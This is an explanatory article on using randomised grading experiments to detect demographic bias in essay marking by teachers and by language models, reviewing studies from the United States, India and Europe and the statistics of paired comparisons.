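# Auditing language model feedback for demographic bias with grading experiments

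## How a grading experiment detects bias

In a grading experiment, a researcher assigns different student identities to identical work and has graders evaluate it. The simplest version uses one essay and two names. For example, a grader might give the essay 4 points out of 6 when the name at the top is "Emily" and later give it 3 when the name is "Lakisha". Because the essay is the same, the writing cannot explain the lower score.

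The gap in marks might be due to the name or to chance. Teachers do not always give the same work the same mark twice, and a language model can return different scores for an identical prompt. A single essay cannot show which explanation is right. If the gap persisted over several hundred essays, chance would become implausible and one could say that the name caused it, but not why. The grader might expect weaker work from Black students, or might be reacting to something else that "Lakisha" suggests, such as a poorer family. Equal marks would not show that the grader was unbiased either, since the two students may have received quite different comments.

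Researchers first ran such experiments on teachers and now run them on language models, which a minority of teachers use for marking. Ipsos surveyed 545 American schoolteachers in April and May 2026 for its *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026). It found that 62 per cent had used AI in their work and that 15 per cent of those users, or about 9 per cent of all teachers, had used it to grade or write feedback. In England, the National Education Union's *State of education* put the share at 7 per cent in February 2026, with a rise from 6 to 10 per cent among secondary teachers within a year. Other figures are higher. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) reports that 16 per cent of American teachers grade with AI at least monthly, and Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* gives 46 per cent of AI-using teachers in England, though it concludes that most use lies outside marking. Roughly one teacher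 in ten seems the safest estimate. According to Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, 58 per cent of American public-school teachers get no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback.

### Why a gap in average grades is not enough

A school can't tell whether its graders are biased just by comparing the average grades of two groups of students. If the averages differ, the graders could be treating equal work unequally, or the work itself could differ. Equal averages don't rule out bias either, because graders could be marking down a group that hands in better work.

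The usual fix is to compare only students with the same standardised test score, but this doesn't fully remove the difference in attainment between groups. Suppose that children from better-off families are on average 10 points ahead in true attainment, and that chance error (a lucky guess, a bad morning) makes up a fifth of the variation in test scores within each group. If two children, one from each group, have the same score, the best estimate of each child's true attainment is a fifth of the way from that score to their own group's average. Those averages are 10 points apart, so the better-off child is still, on average, 2 points ahead. A teacher who knew both children's attainment perfectly, and graded on nothing else, would appear to favour the better-off child by 2 points.

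*Teacher bias or measurement error?* (van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen, 2024) measured this effect in the Netherlands, where primary teachers recommend a secondary-school track for each child at about the age of twelve. Children from poorer or less educated families get lower recommendations than other children with the same test scores, a finding that contributed to a national reform reducing the teachers' role. In the records of 148,019 pupils, measurement error explained 35 to 43 per cent of that gap. The rest is not necessarily bias, because Dutch teachers are also supposed to weigh motivation and classroom behaviour, which the test doesn't measure.

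Every essay has two potential scores: the one it would get under name A and the one it would get under name B. The effect of the name on that essay is the first score minus the second, and a grading experiment estimates the average of this effect over many essays. If the researcher randomly assigns a name to each essay, the essays under each name are a fair sample of the whole set. The two groups will therefore tend to be similar in quality, handwriting, topic, length and every feature that nobody recorded. The estimate can still be off by chance, and the standard error measures how far it would typically stray if someone repeated the experiment.

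### The correspondence design

Social scientists developed this method mainly in studies of hiring, where they call it a correspondence design. The researcher sends evaluators fictitious cases, controls their content and randomly assigns the signals of identity. Each signal, or cue, may be a name, a photograph, a stated label or a dialect.

The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). The two economists answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They sent most employers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose one of each pair to carry a distinctively African-American name. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45 per cent of those with African-American-sounding names. Because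 the names were assigned at random, the difference of 3.2 percentage points must come from them. Bertrand and Mullainathan caution that a name only suggests race, that some employers may have missed the suggestion, and that they measured callbacks rather than job offers.

A larger study of similar design gives a reason to look for bias in essay marking. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) analysed 36,880 applications sent to 9,220 advertisements in 2016 and 2017, with names assigned at random within each advertisement. Callback gaps were widest in jobs that require analytical and interpersonal skill, which employers have to judge largely by impression, and narrower where they could use tests or certificates to assess skill. The comparison between kinds of job is not randomised, so it cannot prove that discretion causes the gap. Still,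 essay graders also use discretion because they have no answer key, and they have even more when writing comments.

### Human graders and language models

A teacher who saw the same essay twice under two names would notice, guess the purpose of the experiment and perhaps mark differently as a result. Experiments on people therefore show each grader a piece of work only once and vary the student's identity between graders. In *Examining Bias in Teacher Evaluations of Students*, Alne, Reiling and Herstad (2023) had 203 Norwegian teachers mark the assignments of one school class. They drew the names at random for each teacher, so one teacher could read an assignment under a Norwegian name and another could read it under a foreign one. A control group marked the work with no names. They found no statistically significant bias by ethnicity or gender, but teachers differed considerably in the grades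 they gave to identical assignments. Such differences are a problem for this design because, when two teachers mark the two versions of an essay, part of any gap between the marks comes from how strict each teacher is. The experiment needs a large number of teachers to average this out.

A language model carries nothing over from one session to the next unless someone supplies it, so a researcher can submit an essay under name A, submit it again under name B in a fresh session, and compare the two scores. The two inputs are a matched pair, identical except for the signal of identity. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses four such pairs for each job posting, changing only the name and holding education, work history, age and gender constant. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) goes further and puts every name in its set on the same profiles. Separate sessions are important because format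 can alter the result. In a charity task described in the second paper, models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) applies both the naive comparison and the experiment to the same material. The researchers first had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching posts in Texas on a scale of 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top rating more often than White applicants, but the pattern reversed when the researchers counted ratings of 4 and above. The estimates were imprecise, and even exact ones would not have separated bias from differences in qualifications.

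The team then wrote eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, changing only names, pronouns and similar details. They had eight models, all since replaced by newer ones, rate the versions. In general, the models rated the women moderately above the men, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately above the White ones. This is the opposite of the bias found among the Boston and Chicago employers, which is a good reason for an audit to test for differences in both directions.

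### Five essays, two names

Suppose a model scores five essays, each in one session under name A and in another under name B.

| Essay | Name A | Name B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 |

The mean difference is 0.2 points. An analyst who ignored the pairing would treat the columns as two unrelated groups of five essays. The variance of the scores (the sum of squared distances from the mean, divided by four) is 1.3 under name A and 0.8 under name B. The standard error of the difference would then be √(1.3/5 + 0.8/5), or about 0.65, more than three times the difference.

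The paired analysis uses only the last column. The differences 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0 have a variance of 0.2, so the standard error is √(0.2/5), or 0.20. The essays range in quality from a 2 to a 5, and the first calculation includes that variation in the uncertainty about the name's effect. The paired analysis removes it by comparing each essay with itself. This makes the standard error much smaller here because the scores in the two columns are closely correlated. With unrelated groups and the same spread of scores, the analyst would need more than ten times as many essays under each name to reach a standard error of 0.20.

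To compare results across grading scales, researchers usually convert a difference into a standardised effect size by dividing it by a standard deviation (the square root of the variance). They have to say which standard deviation they used, because the choice changes the result. The scores in the table have a standard deviation of about 1.02, pooled over the two names, which gives an effect of 0.20. The paired differences have a standard deviation of only 0.45, so dividing by that gives an effect of 0.45. Both effects come from the same one-point difference on one essay. The first is easier to interpret because it compares the gap with how much essays ordinarily differ, and Gaebler and colleagues likewise report their gaps in standard deviations of the scores across the population.

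Five essays are too few to show whether the names affect the scores, whichever calculation is used. Only essay 3 scored differently under the two names. If the names had no effect, its extra point was as likely to appear under B as under A, so once any single essay had moved by a point, a difference at least this large in one direction or the other was certain. Even if all five essays had scored higher under name A, a result that one-sided, in favour of either name, would occur by chance one time in sixteen. The data also do not show that the model is fair. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean paired difference runs from about −0.36 to 0.76, so the data are compatible with a steady disadvantage of half a point, which would matter a great deal to a student.

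### Score, content and tone

So far the outcome has been a number. A grader who also writes comments produces two more outcomes, and these can differ between the names even when the number is the same.

The score is the simplest part of the feedback to compare, but bias in scores is different from inaccuracy. AI tools typically give higher marks than human markers do (Times Higher Education, *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, 2026). A model that added half a point to every essay would be inaccurate, but a grading experiment would find no bias because both versions of each essay would gain the same half point.

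The content of a comment is the faults and merits it mentions. An essay might score 4 under both names, but with different comments. Under one name, the comment points out that the second paragraph offers no evidence. Under the other, it praises the student's lively voice and doesn't mention the missing evidence. The second student gets the same score and a more pleasant comment, but doesn't get the one piece of advice that might have improved the next essay.

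Tone is how a comment addresses and judges the student. Two comments can give much the same advice about missing evidence in different tones, such as "Add a source here and the argument will convince" and "You have failed to support your claim." The OECD describes marking as a dialogue in which teachers' comments give encouragement as well as insight. On that view, a student who gets the right score but a colder comment has been treated worse.

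Matched pairs work for all three, but comments must first be converted into something countable. Someone has to decide whether "needs evidence" and "could use an example" are the same criticism, or whether a remark is warm or condescending. These decisions can introduce errors, and whoever makes them should not know which name the comment was written for. Measuring many features of the comments also raises the chance of a false positive. An analyst who tests an unbiased model on twenty independent measures of content and tone, each at the usual 5 per cent threshold, should expect one to show a significant difference by chance.

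## Exams marked under random identities in India and Europe

For *Discrimination in Grading* (2012), the economists Hanna and Linden ran an exam in an Indian city in 2007 as a competition for prize money. They had local teachers mark each child's paper dozens of times under invented identities, so they could compare the marks the same answers earned when the child appeared to come from a high or a low caste. Caste is a hereditary rank in Hindu society. The four main groups, from highest to lowest prestige, are the Brahmins, Kshatriyas, Vaishyas and Shudras.

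### The Indian exam competition

The researchers went door to door and invited families to enter their children aged 7 to 14 in an exam competition. The best exam in each of two age groups would win 2,500 rupees (about $58), more than half of what parents earned in a month. Sixty-nine children took the exam, which lasted about an hour and a half. The maths questions left graders the least room for opinion and the Hindi questions somewhat more. The art section left the most, because children had to draw their family doing a favourite activity and explain the picture.

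The team removed all identifying details from the exams, photocopied them and gave each of 120 teachers a packet of 25 different exams. This produced 3,000 gradings, or about 43 per exam. Each copy had a cover sheet with a randomly drawn first name, surname, gender, caste and age. Many surnames belong to a single caste, so the researchers drew surname and caste together, and did the same with first name and gender. One copy in eight carried a Brahmin identity. Hanna and Linden found no clear differences among the other three caste groups, so they group them as "low caste" and compare them with the Brahmin copies.

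The teachers came from government and private schools and earned 250 rupees each. They had an answer key for maths and Hindi and knew the maximum points for every question. They could give partial credit but had no guidance on how much. To make sure the teachers noticed the identities, the researchers had them copy each cover sheet onto a grade roster. The teachers also knew that their marks would decide which child won the prize. A member of the research staff marked all 69 exams without any information about the children.

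The analysis uses a regression of this form:

y_ij = βv_ij + δz_i + τ_j + ε_ij

Here y_ij is the mark that teacher j gave to exam i, measured in standard deviations of all the marks. The term v_ij stands for the invented characteristics on the cover sheet, z_i for the child's real ones, τ_j for how generously teacher j marks in general, and ε_ij for everything else. The effect of interest is the coefficient on low caste in β. Because the cover sheets were assigned at random, the extra terms mainly make the estimate more precise than a plain comparison of averages.

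Without controls, exams with a low-caste cover sheet scored 0.084 standard deviations lower, with a standard error of 0.048. After controlling for the child's real characteristics and the teacher's generosity, the gap was 0.081, with a standard error of 0.038. That is about 1.5 marks out of 100, too little to change the rank of a child in the middle of the distribution. Children who really came from lower castes scored 0.41 standard deviations below the others. The invented gender and age made no detectable difference to the marks.

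Even 0.081 is probably too high. The exams that happened to receive low-caste cover sheets were 0.064 standard deviations weaker than the rest by the blind marks, a difference well within what a random draw can produce. When Hanna and Linden add the blind mark to the regression, the caste effect drops to 0.026, with a standard error of 0.013. This smaller estimate deserves more weight, although they prefer the larger one. The blind marker never saw a cover sheet, so adjusting for that mark removes the chance difference between the exams without hiding any discrimination. On this estimate, a low-caste identity lowered a child's score by about half a mark out of 100.

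The gap was no wider in subjects where teachers had more discretion. It was 0.077 in maths, 0.075 in Hindi and 0.056 in art, although the hiring experiments described earlier suggest it should have been widest in art. This may be because teachers also used discretion in Hindi and, to a lesser degree, in maths, where they gave partial credit. They also always marked art last, after they had formed a view of the child, which may have narrowed the gap in that subject.

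### Which teachers marked low-caste exams down, and when

Of the 120 teachers, 81 belonged to the upper castes and 39 to lower ones. The lower-caste teachers marked low-caste exams 0.21 standard deviations lower, while the upper-caste teachers marked them only 0.02 lower, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is the opposite of the pattern expected if teachers favoured their own group. Hanna and Linden had suggested that some low-caste teachers may themselves have come to believe that castes differ in ability.

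The gap also depended on the order of marking. It was about 0.22 standard deviations at the start of a teacher's pile and shrank by roughly 0.01 with each exam, so it had nearly disappeared by the end. Hanna and Linden interpret this as a sign of statistical discrimination, which means using a person's group to guess at something that can't be observed directly. A teacher who has marked only two or three exams doesn't yet know how good a typical one is, or how generous to be with partial credit, and may use caste as a hint about where the child ranks. Taste-based discrimination, which comes from dislike of a group, should not fade after twenty exams.

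Hanna and Linden acknowledge a difficulty with this explanation. A teacher who wanted clues from the cover sheet should have paid most attention to age. By the article's estimates, a real 14-year-old outscored a real 8-year-old by about 1.1 standard deviations, far more than the difference between castes, yet the invented ages had no effect on the marks. Hanna and Linden reply that the teachers may have been poorly informed or bad at such predictions. The findings on order and on the teachers' own caste are also less secure than the average effect. Neither analysis adjusts for the blind mark, although that adjustment removed two thirds of the overall gap, and when the researchers simply compared the first half of each pile with the second, the difference was not statistically significant.

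*Discrimination by Teachers*, an undated working paper by Ramachandran, Rustagi and Soldani, describes a later and much larger Indian experiment that found a heavier penalty, but only for weak work. The 1,733 teachers, recruited in three northern states, each marked two short paragraphs by a single pupil, one in Hindi and one in English. The researchers gave the pupil a surname associated either with the Scheduled Castes, whom Indian society once classed as untouchable, or with the more privileged castes of the "General Category", and varied whether the work was good or poor. Teachers marked poor work 0.29 standard deviations lower when it carried a Scheduled Caste surname. They marked good work slightly higher when it carried one, but this difference was mostly not significant.

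The penalty for poor work was 0.57 among General Category teachers, so the privileged castes were the harsher graders here, the reverse of the 2007 result. The two experiments compare different groups, since Hanna and Linden compared Brahmins with everyone else. They agree on one point, because the Scheduled Castes accounted for the effect when Hanna and Linden used the official categories instead.

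In the experiment by Ramachandran and colleagues, about half of the teachers first watched animations in which a surgeon suffers racial or caste discrimination, and the penalty disappeared in that group. The researchers attribute this to empathy. The animations could also have revealed the experiment's purpose, although teachers who were more prone to giving socially desirable answers did not respond to them differently.

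### Names on European schoolwork

European researchers have mostly used names that suggest an ethnic minority, and most have found no gap in grades. The German and Dutch experiments share a design in which each teacher marked the same ten essays on "My best friend and I", written by children of about ten or eleven. The researchers chose this topic to make teachers notice the names, since earlier graders had sometimes overlooked a name at the top of the page. They changed the friend's name along with the writer's, so the cue appeared several times in every essay.

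Sprietsma (2013), in *Discrimination in grading*, recruited 88 teachers by writing to about 3,500 German primary schools. Essays with Turkish names received 0.11 points less, on a scale of 1 to 6, than the same essays with German names, a gap of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The volunteers were probably more motivated than their colleagues, and Sprietsma expects the bias among German teachers in general to be larger. She also concludes that about 14 per cent of the teachers produced the whole effect. The evidence for that is thin, because none of these teachers marked Turkish names down significantly at the 5 per cent level, only at the 10 per cent level. Sprietsma also gives the Indian caste gap as 3 to 9 per cent, a figure from a 2009 draft; the published range is 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations.

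For *Same Work, Lower Grade?*, van Ewijk (2010) had 113 teachers in the Netherlands mark essays under Dutch names or under Turkish and Moroccan ones. The minority names lowered marks by 0.015 points on a scale of 1 to 10, or about 1 per cent of a standard deviation. Van Ewijk also checked whether teachers with opposite biases were cancelling each other out. At the 10 per cent level, four teachers significantly favoured the Dutch names and seven favoured the minority names, about as many as chance would produce among 113.

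Kisfalusi, Hermann and Keller (2024), in *Discrimination in track recommendation but not in grading*, studied the effect of names typical of the Roma, a large and poor minority in Hungary. They gave 413 teachers six pupils' answers to the same maths or literacy test, without an answer key. Roma names lowered the marks by 0.01 points out of 30. The test did leave room for bias, since the same teachers gave answers under male names a third of a point more than those under female names. The experiment could detect an effect as small as 0.06 standard deviations.

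The most recent of these experiments, *Can Racial Bias in Teachers' Decisions Be Reduced?*, ran in France through 2025. In it, 631 teachers each graded one essay under a French or North African name. Some teachers had a rubric, which made a difference in Quinn's American experiment (described in the next section). Grades did not differ by the origin of the name. The findings are preliminary, and the conference summary gives no effect sizes.

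The table shows the grades alongside the secondary-school track that teachers in all four groups said they would recommend for the child. The effects on grades are the published estimates divided by the standard deviation of all the grades, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. A minus sign means a lower grade under the minority name.

| Experiment | Graders | Effect on grade | Track recommendation, majority name against minority name |
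|---|---|---|---|
| Sprietsma, Germany | 88 | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.04) | Academic track for 27% against 22% |
| van Ewijk, Netherlands | 113 | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) | Average of 4.67 against 4.53 on a scale of seven tracks |
| Kisfalusi and colleagues, Hungary | 413 | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.04) | Track with a final exam for 70% against 66% |
| *Can Racial Bias in Teachers' Decisions Be Reduced?*, France | 631 | No gap, size not given | Lower for North African names |

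Chance alone could account for the apparent contradiction between the German and Dutch results, since the two effects differ by 0.11 standard deviations with a standard error of about 0.07. Sprietsma suggests that Dutch teachers may be more aware of the problem, but that explanation may be unnecessary. The Hungarian experiment is the best evidence that some teachers grade without regard to ethnic names, because it excludes a penalty as large as the German estimate, which the Dutch experiment cannot do.

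The mix of names in a teacher's pile may matter as well as the name on each piece of work. In Germany the penalty was 0.22 points when three of the ten essays had Turkish names and only 0.03 when five did. Van Ewijk compared piles with three and seven minority names and found no significant difference. In Hungary the mix affected recommendations rather than marks. Teachers who saw two Roma names among six recommended lower tracks for Roma pupils than for the others. Those who saw four did not, because they recommended lower tracks for the other pupils rather than higher tracks for the Roma pupils.

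Kisfalusi and colleagues suggest that a pile of tests with many Roma names made teachers think of a segregated school with low standards. If the teachers had instead guessed the purpose of the experiment and tried to look fair, the Roma pupils' recommendations should have risen. The analysis was exploratory and used only half of the tests, so it needs repeating.

### Equal grades, unequal recommendations

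In all four countries, teachers recommended lower tracks for minority names, though not all of the results are strong. In Hungary, Kisfalusi and colleagues' preregistered main analysis found a gap of 2.6 percentage points. The gap is significant at the 5 per cent level only in a one-sided test, and not after they correct for testing several outcomes. They still count it as evidence of discrimination, but the agreement between countries is more persuasive than the Hungarian figure alone.

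In three of the four, the same teachers showed no gap in grades. This is possible because teachers grade work they have just read, but when they make a recommendation they have to predict how the child will do over several years. That also depends on effort, help at home and much else that these teachers could not see.

Suppose a teacher believes that majority pupils average 60 on a scale of attainment and minority pupils average 50. One test is an imperfect guide, so the teacher predicts each pupil's attainment by giving the test score 60 per cent of the weight and the group average 40 per cent. Two pupils, one from each group, both score 70, and the teacher marks both tests correctly. The prediction is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66 for the majority pupil and 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62 for the minority pupil. If the academic track requires a predicted score of 64, the teacher recommends only the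 majority pupil.

Some details of the experiments fit this account. In Hungary, the gap in recommendations was widest for pupils with middling marks, where a few points could change the decision. A very good or very bad test leads to the same recommendation whatever the name. Some Hungarian teachers also complained that they lacked the information to recommend a track.

Dislike of minority groups explains the pattern less well. Van Ewijk asked teachers to rate their feelings towards various groups from 0 to 100, and on average they rated Dutch people about 14 points above Turkish and Moroccan people. But the teachers with the largest gaps graded work under minority names no lower than other teachers did, and their expectations were no lower either. Sprietsma also found no link between teachers' feelings and their grades or expectations.

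Teachers might instead be biased in both judgements but watch themselves more carefully when grading. Van Ewijk doubts this, because teachers trying to look impartial would also have raised their expectations and hidden their feelings, which would have been easy. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, since teachers may have learned to check their grades for fairness without thinking to check their predictions.

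Whatever the cause, the minority pupil in the example loses a place because of other children's results, and would lose it even if the teacher were right about the averages. Later experiments study written feedback, which raises the same problem because a comment reflects both a judgment of the essay and a guess about what the student could manage next.

A teacher who has taught a child for a year has much less need to guess at the child's ability. Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme (2024), in *Discrimination in Grading?*, compared school grades in Germany with standardised tests whose markers knew nothing about the pupils. Minority pupils did worse on both, but the gap was smaller in the teachers' grades, by 0.26 standard deviations in German and 0.20 in maths. The tests may have penalised pupils who struggled with the language, but the pattern also held for minority pupils who were born in Germany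 and spoke only German at home. Bredtmann and colleagues think that teachers make allowances for disadvantage. The comparison isn't an experiment, and school grades also reward taking part in class. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the penalty Sprietsma found among teachers who knew only a pupil's name also occurs in classrooms.

### A pooled estimate from twenty studies

The effects on grades so far are mostly a tenth of a standard deviation or less. Malouff and Thorsteinsson (2016), in *Bias in grading*, combined 23 analyses from 20 experiments, with 1,935 graders in all, and found a much larger pooled effect of g = 0.36. The statistic g is a standardised effect size corrected for small samples.

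Malouff and Thorsteinsson's estimate pools every kind of irrelevant information that might sway a grader, so it is not an estimate of racial or ethnic bias. Some experiments varied the student's race or ethnicity. In others, graders were told that the student had an educational deficiency or had done poor work before, or the student was presented as physically unattractive. Malouff also mentioned gender in an interview with Vukovic (*The Research Files Episode 23*). A grader who knows that a student's last essay was poor has a more obvious reason to expect another poor one than a grader who sees only a surname. Malouff and Thorsteinsson found no type of label with a significantly larger effect than the rest, but with 23 analyses spread over so many types, they could easily have missed a real difference.

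The choice of standard deviation may also enlarge the figure. If every grader in an experiment marks the same essay, the marks vary only because graders disagree, so the standard deviation is smaller than it would be across essays of differing quality, and the standardised effect is larger. In Sprietsma's data, differences between the ten essays account for more than half of the variance in grades. Without that part of the variance, her effect of 0.12 would become about 0.18.

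Publication bias is also a concern. If journals prefer significant results, small experiments that found nothing stay unpublished, and the average of the published ones is too high. The 23 analyses had 1,935 graders in total, an average of about 84 each, or 42 for each version of the student. With groups of that size, the standard error of g is about 0.22, and a result is significant only if g exceeds about 0.43. If the true effect were 0.10 and journals printed only significant results in the expected direction, the published effects would average about 0.52.

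A pooled figure of 0.36 could therefore reflect a true effect of that size, or a small true effect inflated by some selective reporting, and it is impossible to tell which from the totals. Selection is less of a worry with Kisfalusi and colleagues, who registered their hypotheses before collecting data and then published their finding of no gap in marks.

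## One second-grade story, two names and two grading scales

Whether a name affects a grade may depend on the grading scale. David Quinn, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, tested this in an experiment that he published in 2020 and describes in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (2021). He had American teachers rate one child's story twice, first on a general scale and then with a rubric, which spells out what the work must do to earn each rating. Teachers rated the story lower on the general scale when it seemed to come from a Black child, but their rubric ratings were almost the same regardless of the child's apparent race.

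### The story and the two scales

A survey company recruited and paid the teachers, and 1,549 who taught preschool through 12th grade completed the main tasks online. Each read a story in a child's handwriting, supposedly by a boy in the autumn of second grade, about a weekend with his brother and a friend. The story was 22 words long, according to the education news site The Hechinger Report, and full of invented spellings such as "FRIND".

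Quinn randomly gave half the teachers a version in which the brother is called Dashawn and the other half a version in which he is called Connor. Both names came from a list of the most racially distinctive names. Quinn left the teachers to infer the boy's race from his brother's name, because stating it could have made them suspicious.

The teachers first rated the story on a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no explanation of what grade level meant. The next screen showed a rubric with four ratings: the writer fails to recount an event, attempts to recount one, recounts one with some detail, or provides a well-elaborated recount. Teachers could not go back. Quinn always put the rubric second so that its criteria could not influence the general rating.

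To compare the scales, Quinn counted how many teachers rated the story "at grade level" or better on the first scale and "recounts an event with some detail" or better on the second. The table shows his percentages, adjusted for teacher and school characteristics.

| Teachers | Grade level: Dashawn | Grade level: Connor | Gap | Rubric: Dashawn | Rubric: Connor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
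| All | 30.6 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 0.6 |
| White | 30.1 | 38.1 | 8.0 | 36.5 | 37.1 | 0.6 |
| Female | 32.1 | 39.4 | 7.3 | 33.1 | 36.1 | 3.0 |

The three gaps on the grade-level scale are statistically significant, and the three under the rubric are not. However, the overall gap of 4.7 points is barely significant. About 775 teachers read each version, which gives a standard error of roughly 2.4 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 9 points.

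If teachers' impressions of the story were normally distributed, a gap of this size would mean that the name Dashawn lowered them by about 0.13 standard deviations. The standard deviation here measures how much teachers differ when judging a single piece of work. On the same basis, Sprietsma's German estimate would be 0.18, so the American penalty is no larger than the German one.

### Which teachers showed the gap

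The gap came mostly from White teachers and female teachers, while teachers of colour and male teachers showed no significant gap. It was widest, at 13 points, among teachers in schools where no racial or ethnic group had a clear majority. Quinn calls these analyses exploratory, and they are less secure than the main result. White teachers made up 69 per cent of the sample and had a gap of 8 points, compared with 4.7 overall, which implies that the other teachers slightly favoured the Dashawn version. By a rough calculation, the difference between White teachers and the others is only just significant, and Quinn examined several such differences. The Hechinger Report notes that he also had too few White men and women of colour to separate the effects of a teacher's race and gender.

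After the grading, Quinn measured the teachers' racial attitudes. An implicit association test timed how quickly they sorted photographs of Black and White students together with words for competence and incompetence. On average, teachers linked White students with competence more readily, by 0.41 standard deviations. Quinn also asked how warmly they felt towards each group, and their answers showed a small, statistically insignificant preference for White Americans. Neither measure was related to the size of the grading gap.

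The experiment was too small to settle that point. Only 675 teachers produced valid scores on the association test. If Quinn had split them into a more biased and a less biased half, about 170 teachers in each half would have read each version of the story. The gaps in the two halves would have had to differ by about 14 points, three times the average gap, for the difference to be statistically significant. The teachers also took the test after reading about Dashawn or Connor, which may have changed their answers. Quinn accepted that risk because a test of racial attitudes before the grading could have made them more careful about their marks.

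*Bias in the Air* (Chin, Quinn and colleagues, 2020) found that American counties whose teachers hold more racial bias on average have larger gaps between White and Black students in test scores and suspensions. But those counties may differ in many other ways, and neither outcome is a grade a teacher gave to a piece of work.

### Do vague standards let bias in?

According to Quinn, the grade-level scale left teachers too much to decide. It did not specify whether spelling, creativity or organisation mattered most, or what separated "slightly above" from "above". An unsure teacher could rely on expectations about the child, and might read "FRIND" as a charming slip if the writer's brother was called Connor but as a sign of weakness if he was called Dashawn. The teachers taught everything from preschool to 12th grade, so many probably had little idea what a second-grader normally writes. With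 the rubric, they judged the story itself instead of comparing it with other second-graders' work.

Quinn gave a second reason in an interview for Edutopia's *4 Ways to Fight Bias in Grading* (2022). He argued that a rubric slows the grader down, so the rating depends less on gut reaction. Stress, tiredness and time pressure have the opposite effect. The experiment offers little support for this part of the explanation because the teachers had no time limit on either scale.

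The results fit the idea that vague standards leave room for bias, but they are weaker evidence for it than they look. A significant gap on one scale and a non-significant gap on the other do not establish that the gaps differ. The rubric gap of 0.6 points has a confidence interval from about −4 to 5 points, which includes the 4.7 found on the first scale. The relevant test is of the 4.1-point difference between the gaps, and the Education Next article does not report one. Because the same teachers gave both ratings, the standard error of that difference depends on the correlation between the two ratings. By a rough calculation, the difference is significant only if that correlation was above about 0.6, which is possible but fairly high.

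Even if the gap did shrink, the order of the scales could explain it. Every teacher who used the rubric had already read and rated the story, and the second look may have weakened the influence of the name. Randomising the order, or giving each teacher only one of the scales, would have removed this doubt.

Quinn also can't rule out that the number of points on each scale mattered, but this seems less likely. On each scale, roughly a third of the teachers rated the story high enough to meet the cut-off. If teachers had relied on the same general impression both times, the two cut-offs should have produced similar gaps, however many points each scale had.

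The hardest problem is that the rubric was narrower as well as clearer. It covered only how well the boy recounted an event, and ignored spelling, punctuation and handwriting. Teachers may still have been biased about those things but had no chance to show it. The rubric did leave some room for judgement, since 37 per cent of teachers thought the story gave some detail and the rest thought it did not. But the experiment can't show whether the teachers had become fairer or had only been asked about something on which they were never biased. The difference matters to a school that wants an overall grade for writing, which a rubric about recounting events can't provide.

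### Other tests of rubrics

Jackson's *The Influence of Implicit and Explicit Gender Bias on Grading* (2016) avoided the problem of order by randomly giving some graders a rubric and others none. The 216 graders, all American undergraduates, marked an essay about computers under a male name, a female name or no name. Jackson's rubric was also broader than Quinn's, with four objectives that included content and writing mechanics.

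Without the rubric, the essay scored 3.5 percentage points lower under the female name than under the male one. With the rubric, the gap was 3.1 points. Neither gap was significant. The rubric lowered marks by about 8 points under both names. Jackson suggests that it may have increased bias among students who strongly associated science with men, though the interaction was not significant. The change in the gap has a standard error of about 5 points, so the experiment could have missed a substantial decrease or increase in bias.

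A later experiment gives a clearer reason to doubt that rubrics keep expectations about a student from affecting the score. In *Cognitive Bias in the Rubric Evaluation of Student Performance* (Reibel, 2022), 219 White educators marked the same essay with a four-point rubric. The student was called Jake or Jamal, and some educators also read a short profile that described his earlier work in a positive or a negative tone. The essay averaged 2.65 under Jake's name and 2.60 under Jamal's, which was not a significant difference. But it averaged 2.93 with the positive profile and 2.43 with the negative one, a gap of about 0.65 standard deviations.

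Reibel's experiment had no group without a rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric reduced a racial gap. It was also too small to rule out a gap as large as the one Quinn found on the grade-level scale. The French experiment gave a rubric to only some teachers, but there was no gap in grades for it to reduce.

Discretion also seems to explain only part of the bias. The Hungarian teachers showed no ethnic bias when they marked without an answer key, and the caste gap Hanna and Linden found was no wider in art than in maths. Vague standards may let bias affect a grade, but the grader must also hold an expectation that the name brings to mind.

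### What one story can support

Because the names were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to conclude that they caused the gap on the grade-level scale, though the gap was only narrowly significant. That conclusion applies only to Dashawn and Connor in this story. More teachers would have made the estimate more precise but would not have shown whether the gap is the same for a better story, a girl's story or another pair of names. In the experiment by Ramachandran and colleagues, Indian teachers penalised Scheduled Caste surnames only on poor work, so the quality of the writing may matter a great deal.

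The setting was artificial too. The boy was imaginary, his rating had no consequences and the teachers received no training in using the rubric. Teachers might be fairer to a child they know, or they might already have firm opinions of that child that a rubric would not change. Quinn thinks his results may apply better to state writing exams and similar tests, where markers don't know the students but can pick up clues to their identity from the essays.

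He told Samuels (2020), in *Looking to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading?*, that the findings were a "proof of concept" and that rubrics would not be the only answer. Advice to teachers has since become more confident. *Can Rubrics Reduce Grading Bias?* (2025), a column from ASCD, an American educators' association, concludes that rubrics are "well worth the effort" for teachers concerned about bias. They may be, since they take little effort and have other uses, but the evidence that they reduce racial bias still comes mainly from the grading of one short story.

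### A prediction for language models

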